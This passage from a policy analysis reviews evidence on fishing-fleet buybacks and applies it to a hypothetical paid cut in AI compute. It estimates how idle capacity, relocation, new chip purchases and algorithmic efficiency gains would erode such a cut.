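Data on individual boats provide better evidence. Stephan and Vieira cite work by Sean Pascoe and colleagues on the northern prawn fleet, which found that the least efficient boats left through the buyback. The boats that stayed became more efficient because the grounds were less crowded and catch rates were higher. General prosperity could explain a rise in the fleet's average, but not why it was the weakest boats that sold.

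New reached a different result for tuna. He estimated the most that a boat could catch with a given number of longline sets and hooks, and measured how far each boat fell short. On average, boats caught 77 per cent of their potential. They were slightly less efficient when the fleet was larger, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant, and New concluded that the smaller fleet had a negligible effect. His measure of fleet size was one number for each year, so anything else that changed from year to year could obscure the result.

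New's finding is consistent with the rise in tuna productivity. If 60 boats set the hooks that 100 used to set, each hook may catch no more than before, but the fleet needs 40 fewer boats. Stephan and Vieira's index includes that saving because it counts capital and labour, while New's measure of a boat's efficiency leaves it out because his main inputs are sets and hooks.

Higher productivity did not make these fisheries larger either. The value of the trawlers' catch, adjusted for inflation, fell from A$83 million in 1999–2000 to A$38.8 million in 2011–12, mainly because they caught 90 per cent less orange roughy.

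There is less evidence on fish stocks. The index of trawl stocks fell until about 2006–07, around the time of the package, then held roughly steady up to 2010–11 without recovering. Gummy and school shark, the main catch of the gillnet boats, were also roughly steady after 2003–04, while tiger prawn stocks grew. The tuna and swordfish roam the Pacific, where other countries' fleets also catch them, so a cut in Australia's fleet could do little for them by itself.

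### Results elsewhere, by aim

Few researchers have compared buybacks across countries on anything besides capacity. Between December 2007 and February 2008, researchers interviewed nine managers, academics and consultants about four schemes: Australia's South East Trawl buyback of the 1990s, the US Pacific groundfish buyback, British Columbia's salmon buybacks and Norway's buybacks of purse seiners, which catch herring and mackerel in encircling nets. They combined the interviews with published studies to assess capacity, profits, and effects on people and fish. The panel was small and some members had helped to manage the fisheries they were judging, so the results are informed opinions.

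Removing licences was the easiest aim to meet. The last Canadian round retired the 1,400 salmon licences it aimed for, but the fleet's catching effort hardly fell. The Pacific groundfish buyback removed productive boats because it ranked bids by catch history, but the remaining fleet could have shrunk by another 30 per cent and still caught its whole quota.

Profits after buybacks have been mixed, and fish prices account for much of the variation. Fox and colleagues found that after the Australian buyback, profits rose for every class of boat and productivity rose by 39 per cent on average, though higher fish prices may explain part of the gain in profit. In British Columbia, farmed salmon pushed prices down while poor conditions at sea cut the catch, and the remaining fleet probably became less profitable. Licence prices there still more than doubled for seine boats and tripled for gillnetters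 and trollers. In Norway, the purse seiners' profits did not clearly improve until the mid-1990s, after their buybacks had ended. Their catch in 2001 was worth about 70 per cent more than in 1979, mainly because of higher prices, while costs other than labour were about 15 per cent lower. Both the buybacks and the trade in licences between owners may have helped lower these costs.

The American case shows how easily a buyback can get credit for gains that have other causes. Groundfish revenue averaged $38 million a year from 2006 to 2010 and rose to $54 million in 2011, eight years after the buyback. Transferable quotas, which began that year, are the more likely cause. An earlier rise of 20 to 30 per cent, soon after the buyback, is more likely to have resulted from it, though nobody fully understood the reasons.

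Norway's herring recovered, but the fleet's catch had been under tighter control since the stock collapsed in the late 1960s. In the Pacific groundfish fishery, officials classed nine species as overfished in 2002 and eight in 2012. Canada banned cod fishing off Newfoundland in 1992 and bought out boats, but the cod had not recovered two decades later. A stock can fail to grow even when almost nobody is fishing, so a lack of recovery doesn't prove that the buyback failed.

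Governments rarely designed buybacks to protect jobs, and some communities were hurt more than others. Crescent City in California lost 88 per cent of its groundfish trawlers to the buyback, and Bellingham in Washington lost all of them. In British Columbia, small independent owners were more likely to sell, which hurt remote northern towns most. Displaced fishers in Australia and Norway found other work more easily because jobs were plentiful.

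### North Sea cod and plaice

The European Court of Auditors found that EU measures had not matched fleets to the fish available, and estimated that effective capacity had grown. National ministers welcomed the audit in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 12/2011* (2012). They noted that they were already discussing reform, but neither accepted nor disputed the audit's findings.

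While the Court was still gathering views, Britain's National Federation of Fishermen's Organisations (NFFO, 2011) argued the opposite, that scrapping schemes in the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and France had contributed substantially, and perhaps pivotally, to reducing the share of fish that boats kill each year. It said the benefit to North Sea cod and plaice "seems inarguable". It also objected to the Court's emphasis on physical capacity, saying that modern herring and mackerel boats could catch their quotas many times over but keep to them and make good profits.

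The Court and the federation could both be right, because scrapping can help one stock even if the fleet still has too much capacity across the whole Union. The federation's explanation is also plausible. Boats that have used up their cod quota may still catch cod and throw them back dead, so fewer boats can mean fewer dead cod even if the quota stays the same.

But the federation gave no figures, and it represents the industry that received the payments. The French cod schemes that the Court examined had paid for boats with almost no cod in their catch, so they can't have done much for cod stocks. Denmark's fleet shrank after 2003 mostly through transferable quotas, a system the federation praised for needing little public money. Catch limits in the north-east Atlantic also moved closer to scientific advice between 2005 and 2010, which alone should have reduced fishing mortality.

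To test the claim, researchers would need yearly estimates of cod and plaice deaths from fishing, and records of the scrapped boats' catch of each species. If those boats had caught 10 per cent of the cod and cod deaths from fishing fell by 40 per cent, scrapping could directly explain at most a quarter of the fall.

### Separating the buyback from everything else

Suppose 100 boats land 5,000 tonnes of fish a year under a fixed catch limit. The fish sell for $4,000 a tonne, each boat has yearly costs of $150,000 whether or not it fishes, and fuel and other running costs come to $1,200 a tonne. The fleet earns $20 million and spends $21 million, so it loses $1 million. A government then buys 40 of the boats, while the price of fish falls to $3,500 a tonne and running costs rise by a fifth. The remaining 60 boats land the same 5,000 tonnes and make a profit of $1.3 million.

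Comparing profits before and after the buyback gives a gain of $2.3 million. Without the buyback, however, 100 boats would have lost $4.7 million at the new prices, so its effect appears to be $6 million. But if 20 of the 40 sellers would have quit anyway because of the low prices, the fleet without the buyback would have been 80 boats losing $1.7 million, and the buyback's effect was only $3 million. The fishery's accounts would show the $2.3 million gain, but the other two estimates depend on guesses about boats that are no longer there.

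Governments also choose fisheries for buybacks because those fisheries are doing badly. Bad years often end by themselves, so some of these fisheries would have improved without a buyback. A fair comparison therefore needs similarly troubled fisheries that got no buyback, rather than healthy ones, but governments seldom leave troubled fisheries without one.

Studies of individual boats, like the one on the northern prawn fleet, can show which boats left and how the rest changed. Dividing by an index of the fish stock can remove much of the effect of good or bad years. Neither method can separate the effect of a buyback from that of a catch limit that managers cut at the same time, because both changes affect the same boats in the same season.

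It may not make sense to separate the effects of a buyback from those of lower catch limits if owners accept the limits only because the government pays some of them to leave. In 2022 members of Australia's South East trawl association asked for help with restructuring their fleet. The government granted it after AFMA had set that year's quotas, and World Fishing quotes the industry's view that such tough steps are possible only with fewer, more profitable boats. If so, the buyback deserves some of the credit for the lower limits and for any fish they save. But owners who want to be paid have an incentive to say this, and AFMA can set quotas without their consent.

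## Unused and relocated capacity in a paid cut to AI compute

Some researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence want governments to limit AI compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. A government that paid owners to give up compute would have the same worries as a fishing agency that buys back boats. Some of the capacity it bought might have been idle already, some might be moved elsewhere, and new purchases might replace the rest.

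### Who has proposed paying

No government appears to have tried paying for a cut to AI compute, and the few proposals that mention payment give few details of how it would work. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. It drafts a treaty that would ban large training runs and move most AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments could buy chips outright or offer owners cheap electricity for bringing them in. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them. Scher and colleagues expect payments to help most with clusters of about 100 chips or fewer, which are hard to find. The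 payments are meant to locate chips, most of which would go on running existing models.

The blog post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* suggests buying out the companies that make advanced chips and paying people who hand over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up". It gives no price, budget or rules on who could sell.

Other plans rely mainly on orders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring AI companies to spend, for example, 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research if AI passes a danger threshold. Those incentives could include payment for using compute differently, but not for having less of it. A paid cut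 to compute is therefore hypothetical, and the fishing schemes can only suggest where it might leak.

### What the money would buy

| Purchase | Nearest fishing counterpart | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Vessel | The owner installs new chips in the same building |
| A site with power and cooling | Licence, if power is scarce | The owner moves the chips to another site |
| A cloud contract | Hire of someone else's boat | The cloud company rents the chips to another customer |
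| A promise not to train above a limit | Catch right | The owner uses the chips for everything below the limit |

A shortage of electricity can make a data centre site work like a fishing licence, even though there is no general cap on data centres. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had not really been short of chips in recent years: "We were short the space or the power." A government that bought only the chips would leave such an owner with the scarcer asset. Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts, so retiring 100,000 of them would free 70 megawatts for their replacements.

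Buying out a cloud contract does not remove any hardware. It ends both sides' obligations, and the chips go to the next paying customer. The buyout would reduce compute only if the cloud company also agreed to retire the chips.

The promise not to train above a limit is the closest equivalent to a catch right, but a fishing quota is a share of a fixed total, and nobody caps the world's total training. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. By their figures, 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours and 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days, so an owner of 100,000 could sell 99% of them and still break the limit within two weeks.

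The number of chips matters more for the largest models. In the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. With half as many chips, the same run would take about twice as long. A company can also keep its promise and still improve its systems, because extra compute spent on each answer can replace some training compute, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains.

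Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than boats. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's technology policy centre CITP, puts their useful life at one to three years. The industry counters that chips too old for frontier training can move to inference and then to general scientific computing. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) calls this logic sound in principle. If it holds, owners may be right to write off their chips over five or six years, even though a chip is competitive at the frontier for only one or two.

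AI chips' short lives make deadweight likely, since owners would be keenest to sell chips they were about to replace. An agency comparing bids would have to allow for the years each chip has left as well as its speed. Suppose one owner offers an old chip with a year of use left for $6,000, and another offers a chip that is four times as fast and has three years left for $36,000. The old chip costs less per unit of speed ($6,000 against $9,000) but twice as much per unit of speed for each year of use prevented ($6,000 against $3,000). Buying the faster chip would still cut capacity for only three years, unless the agency also bought the owner's right to replace it.

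### Idle, ordered and convertible chips

In New England, half of the groundfish permits yielded little or no fish, but AI chips don't seem to sit idle on anything like that scale. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "everything is sold out" on an earnings call in August 2025, but that the company later distinguished between chip sales and cloud rentals. Hugging Face's 2026 analysis *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that compute shortages still held back both training and inference.

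Unused capacity is more likely to be in chips that are already in use. Princeton CITP quotes an unnamed Google engineer who treated 60 to 70 per cent utilisation as standard for AI work. At 65 per cent, 100 chips do the work of 65 fully busy ones. If a government bought 20 of them, the other 80 could do the same work by running at 81 per cent. If owners can't run chips above 90 per cent, the government would have to buy 28 to reduce the total work done at all.

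The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one engineer talking about how fast chips fail. Owners also need spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, and running chips harder would wear them out faster. Still, buying the first chips from such a fleet could reduce its output very little.

A chip that is busy generating text uses less than 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, according to Yuan and Long (2026) in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. The job needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic. The owner can't easily use the spare capacity to produce more text, but training a model would use much more of it. So a chip that does modest work for customers may be worth far more to a company that wants to train a model.

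Capacity on order is easier to see. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade. About 80 per cent of that, or $414 billion, is reportedly non-cancellable. If a government retired some of the chips such a company uses today, the company would still have to pay for new capacity under those contracts. The government would also need to buy out the orders, paying both the suppliers and the customer.

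It is unclear how many powered sites stand empty. Hood's remark suggests that at Microsoft, buildings and electricity were scarcer than chips, so some chips may have been waiting for a site. If so, the waiting chips could fill each rack that a buyback emptied.

The closest counterpart to latent capacity may be chips that run existing models but could train new ones. Most AI chips are general-purpose, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out, and the seller has no control over what a buyer does with them. A company might have 60,000 chips serving customers and 40,000 training models. If a government bought the 40,000 training chips, the company could keep training at the same rate by switching 40,000 of its other chips to training. It would then have to serve fewer customers or rent chips elsewhere to serve the rest.

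A rule on how the company uses its chips could block this. If the company had to keep 70 per cent of its remaining chips serving customers, it could use at most 18,000 for anything else. Adding AI Futures Project's 25 per cent for safety research would leave at most 3,000 for developing more capable models. Auditors with access to the company's records would have to check both shares.

Some AI chips can't be converted to training. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip, made by the start-up Taalas, that has a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, permanently etched into its circuits. The chip runs that model very fast, by the company's figures, but can't train another. A government that wanted to slow training could buy only chips that can train. Few owners want single-model chips while better models keep appearing, but a pause on new models would make them more attractive, according to Mint's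 *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, co-written by Fithian.

### Renting and moving abroad

An owner who sells chips can rent others over the internet the next day, without moving staff or equipment. Scher and colleagues note that using distant chips is already common in cloud computing. The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that data centres will move to wherever chips and power together cost least, because hardly anyone except high-frequency traders cares where the building is. A boat can change fishing grounds too, but its crew and catch have to travel with it.

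A scheme that targeted one type of chip would also push owners towards others. Anthropic first trained its models on Nvidia chips but has since moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google, according to Just Security. Switching takes engineering work, but Anthropic evidently found it worthwhile.

Whether relocation counts as leakage depends on the aim of the scheme. If a government wants to relieve its own electricity grid, moving a data centre abroad counts as a real cut. If it wants to reduce the risk from powerful models, the move achieves almost nothing, because a model trained in one country can be used anywhere.

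The best evidence on how chips move comes from US export controls on sales to China, which are bans rather than payments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The group was supporting a bill to track chips, so it had reason to stress the problem. Scher and colleagues think the total by late 2025 was between 100,000 and a million H100s, a tenfold range that shows how little is known about where chips go after they are sold.

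Buyers also turned to chips that the rules still allowed. Chinese companies could at the time buy Nvidia's H20, which was well suited to inference, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* described it as a significant gap in the controls. Washington later required a licence for the H20. In December 2025 it approved sales of some chips more advanced than the H20, but The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that security requirements held up the shipments.

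A control on shipping chips doesn't stop a foreign company from renting the same chips in a third country, unless the rules also cover remote use. The Indian Express describes draft US rules from March 2026 that would have partly closed such gaps. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence unless the buyer ran software that stops the chips from being linked into a larger cluster and the exporter monitored them. US officials might also visit sites with up to 200,000 chips. Saif Khan, a former US security official, said the rules could help against diversion but were too broad.

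The smuggling estimates apply only partly to a buyback. Smugglers profit because chips sell for more where they are banned than where they are legal, and a buyback alone bans nothing. Sellers who wanted compute again could buy or rent it legally, which is cheaper and safer than smuggling. If a government also barred the owners it paid from buying again, the export controls would be a much closer guide to what might happen.

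### New chips as open entry

Anyone with enough money and electricity can add AI compute, unless export controls exclude them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or almost $1 billion a day, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 chips, about as many as Fithian thinks it took to train GPT-6 Astra, would cost $3.1 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business earns in a little over three days. A buyback of that size would be very small compared with new sales, though the comparison is rough because Nvidia's revenue includes networking equipment and newer, more expensive chips.

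Sellers could also replace their sold capacity for less than it originally cost. The price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If a government paid what a chip had cost three years earlier, the seller could buy almost three times as much computing power with the money. Paying the second-hand price would avoid this, but the seller could still replace the chip.

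How far new chips would offset the cut depends on whether the factories have spare capacity. Suppose the world's factories make 400,000 chips a year and can't make more. If a government destroys 100,000 old chips and their owners order 100,000 replacements, other buyers get 100,000 fewer, so the world's total still falls by 100,000. If the factories can expand to meet the orders, the new chips cancel the cut. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly argues that when supply can't grow, selling chips to China leaves fewer for other customers. A shortage therefore delays leakage, but it also raises prices, which gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories.

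The counterpart of limited entry would be a cap on new chip sales. The closest precedent is a Biden-era export rule that the Trump administration withdrew. According to *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, from the law firm Steptoe, most US trading partners could each have ordered the equivalent of 50,000 H100s until 2027 without a special licence. But individual buyers could also have ordered up to 1,700 each without a licence, outside the national cap, so thirty such buyers could together have ordered 51,000, more than the cap. British fishing boat owners exploited a similar gap by building boats just under 10 metres long.

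*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a system closer to tradable catch rights. It would limit the computing that companies do to run AI and create a market that rewards efficiency. The proposal aims to lower emissions and to let academics and smaller companies earn money from being efficient. A cap on running models would not necessarily limit training.

US public money currently helps expand AI compute. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, a campaign document, lists federal tax credits for data centres and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's AI. A government that paid to retire chips while subsidising new data centres would repeat what the European Fisheries Fund did when it paid to scrap some boats and refit others.

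### Why compute might be easier to hold down

Many yards can build a fishing boat, but very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Mint reports that transporting each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could, in the worst case, halt production, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

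This makes limiting entry more practical than in most fisheries, if the main governments agree to it. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking those already sold, but warns that this would change if production spread to more places. A production limit would also stop sellers from replacing their chips, with no need to police each seller.

Chips are also concentrated in large sites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent, by their size and electricity use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Fithian adds that businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because writing it off saves them money. An agency would therefore know what most large owners have, whereas fishing agencies often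 didn't know what engines and gear boats had.

It could also check what the remaining chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up a data centre's verified uses and comparing the total with its chips' capacity, to see whether enough is left over for a banned training run. This is harder where much of the fleet is idle, because the operator must show that the unused 35 per cent really was idle. Operators can also misstate the work done. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 calculations might have involved 1.5 × 10^25.

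An agency can destroy a chip as thoroughly as a boat. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to treat even broken chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and they couldn't sell the parts without permission. Unlike a boat, a chip could also be built to need repeated authorisation to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes circuits that stop working unless they receive a new, digitally signed licence, and one of its calculations assumes two licences a day. An agency that had paid for a chip could disable it, wherever it had gone, by no longer issuing licences. But today's chips don't have such circuits, and Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a determined government to take two to five years to develop.

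These advantages mostly help enforce a limit on production or use and do little for a payment without one. If there is a limit, it is less clear what the payment would add. Boats last for decades, so closing a fishery to newcomers shrinks the fleet slowly, and a buyback speeds that up. If AI chips last three years and their ages are evenly spread, a halt to new ones would remove a third of the stock in a year and all of it in three. If they last six years, half would be gone after three. Owners would probably make old chips last longer once they couldn't buy new ones, so the real decline would be slower.

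Payment could still matter for consent or speed. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might centralise chips through its power to take private property for public use, which requires compensation. That would be a compulsory buyback, like the Australian prawn scheme, so owners couldn't choose to sell only their worst chips. At $31,000 each, a million H100s would cost $31 billion, about 200 times what Congress authorised for all ten federal fishing buybacks between 1976 and 1999.

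## Efficiency gains and anticipation in AI compute

Even if a government bought only chips that were in use, kept the rest from moving abroad and stopped anyone from replacing those it bought, the remaining chips would still do more each year. AI developers keep raising algorithmic efficiency, the AI performance they get from a given amount of compute, by finding better model designs, training methods and training data. These gains are AI's counterpart to capacity creep in fishing, and they come far faster than efficiency gains in trawlers.

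Researchers usually measure the gain as the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If the need falls to a third in a year, one chip can do what three did a year earlier. The formula for how long a fishing cut lasts works here too, with the yearly multiple m in place of 1 + g:

T = −ln(1 − r) / ln(m)

If better methods make AI compute 3 times as efficient each year, they cancel a 50 per cent cut in compute in about 7.6 months (0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63 years). At 6 times a year, they cancel it in 4.6 months. In a fishing fleet, technological creep that raises fishing power by 3 per cent a year would take 23 years to cancel a 50 per cent cut in capacity.

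### Where the estimates come from

The figure of about 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 language model results on two text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a model that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. The compute needed to reach a set score halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, reports an objection by Parker Whitfill of MIT that the true rate might be up to nine times lower.

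Models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. To estimate how far extra compute alone raises a model on that scale, it uses three families of Llama, Meta's language models, because models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Better methods added about 0.297 points a year to the leading models. To match one year of that gain through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

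But the 0.168 depends on only 12 models. Two of the three families imply 4- to 5-fold gains a year, and the third implies 20-fold gains. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, the central figure rose to 9.

The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with a level of performance that someone has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty on chips, lists the models that reached each of several performance levels with less training compute than any before. It fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed for each level fell. For 2023 to 2025, the median rate was 16 times a year and a weighted average was about 60 times.

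Each line runs through only a handful of models, so odd cases can distort it. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 appeared about a month after the rival model Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two would mean a gain of 244 million times a year. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two models that used very large amounts of compute drove the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. The critic also noted that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, yet still forecast a thirteenfold gain at one level for the year to September 2026. The post's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

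Two further estimates fall between these. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50, and describes the evidence as poor.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to cancel a 50 per cent cut | Time to cancel a 90 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 months |
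| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 months |
| Fishing creep | 1.03 times | 23 years | 78 years |

The relevant row depends on what the government fears. If it fears one particular ability, such as expert help with making a weapon, and some model already has it, the catch-up rate shows how soon people with far less compute could copy it. If it wants to hold back the most capable models, the lower estimates are a better guide. Catching up is easier partly because a small model can be trained on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97 per cent of the larger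 one's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A cut that stopped companies from building the next large model would also deprive small models of the output that makes such fast catching up possible.

### What a cut would delay

Gradual gains in catching power can defeat the purpose of a fishing buyback without being leakage from it. The same is true of efficiency gains in AI, because methods would have improved without the cut in compute. Halving compute leaves developers with half the effective capacity they would otherwise have had, both this year and next year, so the useful measure is how much the cut delays them.

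AI compute is growing, whereas fishing fleets were mostly shrinking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Efficiency triples each year, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold. If a government halved the compute and growth then resumed at the old pace, developers would make up the loss in ln 2 / ln 15 years, or about three months. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a similar answer. Halving compute lowers a model's score by 0.116 points (0.168 × 0.693), and leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year, so the loss equals about two and a half months of progress.

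A freeze on growth would matter much more than halving compute once. If today's effective compute is 1, after two years it would be 225 without any cut, 112 if the government had halved compute and let growth resume, and 4.5 if it had halved compute and then frozen the amount. The halving accounts for a factor of 2 and the freeze for a factor of 25. Only the halving resembles a buyback, while the freeze is a form of limited entry.

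Keeping effective compute down, rather than setting it back temporarily, would take repeated cuts on a scale that no fishing agency has faced. If efficiency tripled each year, holding effective compute at half of today's level for three years would mean cutting physical compute to 1/54 of today's amount by the end, or less than 2 per cent. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the remaining share would be about 0.2 per cent.

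Efficiency gains also weaken rules based on a training limit. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering the limit and that small, unmonitored clusters would come to matter. The draft treaty's limit is the amount of computation that 1,000 H100 chips can do in about 12 days. If efficiency grows 3 times a year, 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after 25 months, and clusters much smaller than 100 chips are hard to find. If it grows 20 times a year, this would take nine months. *The Closing Window* adds that limits on compute would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

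### Whether less compute slows the research

AI researchers test new methods by training models, so a cut to compute may also slow efficiency creep, whereas new sonar for fishing boats isn't developed by using other boats. According to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users.

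Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which efficiency gains depend entirely on growth in compute. They assume that ideas may get harder to find as the field advances, and that compute for experiments, not researchers' time, limits how fast they are found. In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to that of experiment compute. If experiment compute grows half as fast, so do efficiency and the length of task that AI agents can complete. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

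In the same model, a single cut in compute slows efficiency gains for a while, but the old rate returns once compute grows at its old pace again. A lasting freeze makes the gains fade, so the times in the table would be too short for a government that cut compute and then held it down. But the model rules out a case that many researchers take seriously, in which AI systems do so much of the research that progress speeds up without more chips.

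Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models and estimated how much compute their inventors needed. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

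Barnett's count relies on published papers, which rarely include failed experiments or the later work of checking that an idea still holds in a very large model. It also excludes the companies' secret methods. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and drop bad ideas sooner. But the compute used for a typical improvement has been more than doubling each year. If that continued, the median improvement in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that hardly mattered in the past might matter more by then.

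The most important algorithmic advances may also need the most compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test.

The benefits of efficiency improvements can also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested explained a gain of less than 10-fold, and others they found in the literature explained less than another 10-fold. They traced most of the rest to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The larger was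 the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from an older design called the LSTM. According to their measurements, as quoted by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in one about 30 times larger. At that rate, a developer that halved the size of a run would lose about a quarter of the transformer's advantage, in addition to the lost compute.

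Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated about five orders of magnitude to the scale of modern training. Even if they are right about the past, a long compute shortage could change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods may have favoured large runs because compute was growing, and that researchers facing a lasting limit might develop methods that make better use of small runs.

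Halving compute once would probably slow improvement in methods only a little. Holding compute at a few per cent of today's level might slow it a lot, but no buyback on a plausible budget could keep compute that low on its own.

### Different rates for different tasks

The rate of efficiency gains also depends on the task. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, and by 11 times on a test of hard mathematics. If those dates are about 20 months apart, the yearly gains are roughly 3.4 and 4.2 times, and would offset a 50 per cent cut in compute in about seven months for the first task and six for the second.

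The level of performance makes a bigger difference. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the whole period, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. For the most capable models, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. A cut in compute would therefore hold back these models much more than it would stop people from reproducing modest ones with little compute. This would suit a government that worries mainly about the frontier, but not one that worries about misuse of abilities that are already common.

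### Swapping one kind of compute for another

Boat owners limited by a tonnage cap bought better gear, and AI developers can also replace a scarce input with a less scarce one. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. New post-training techniques then let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance.

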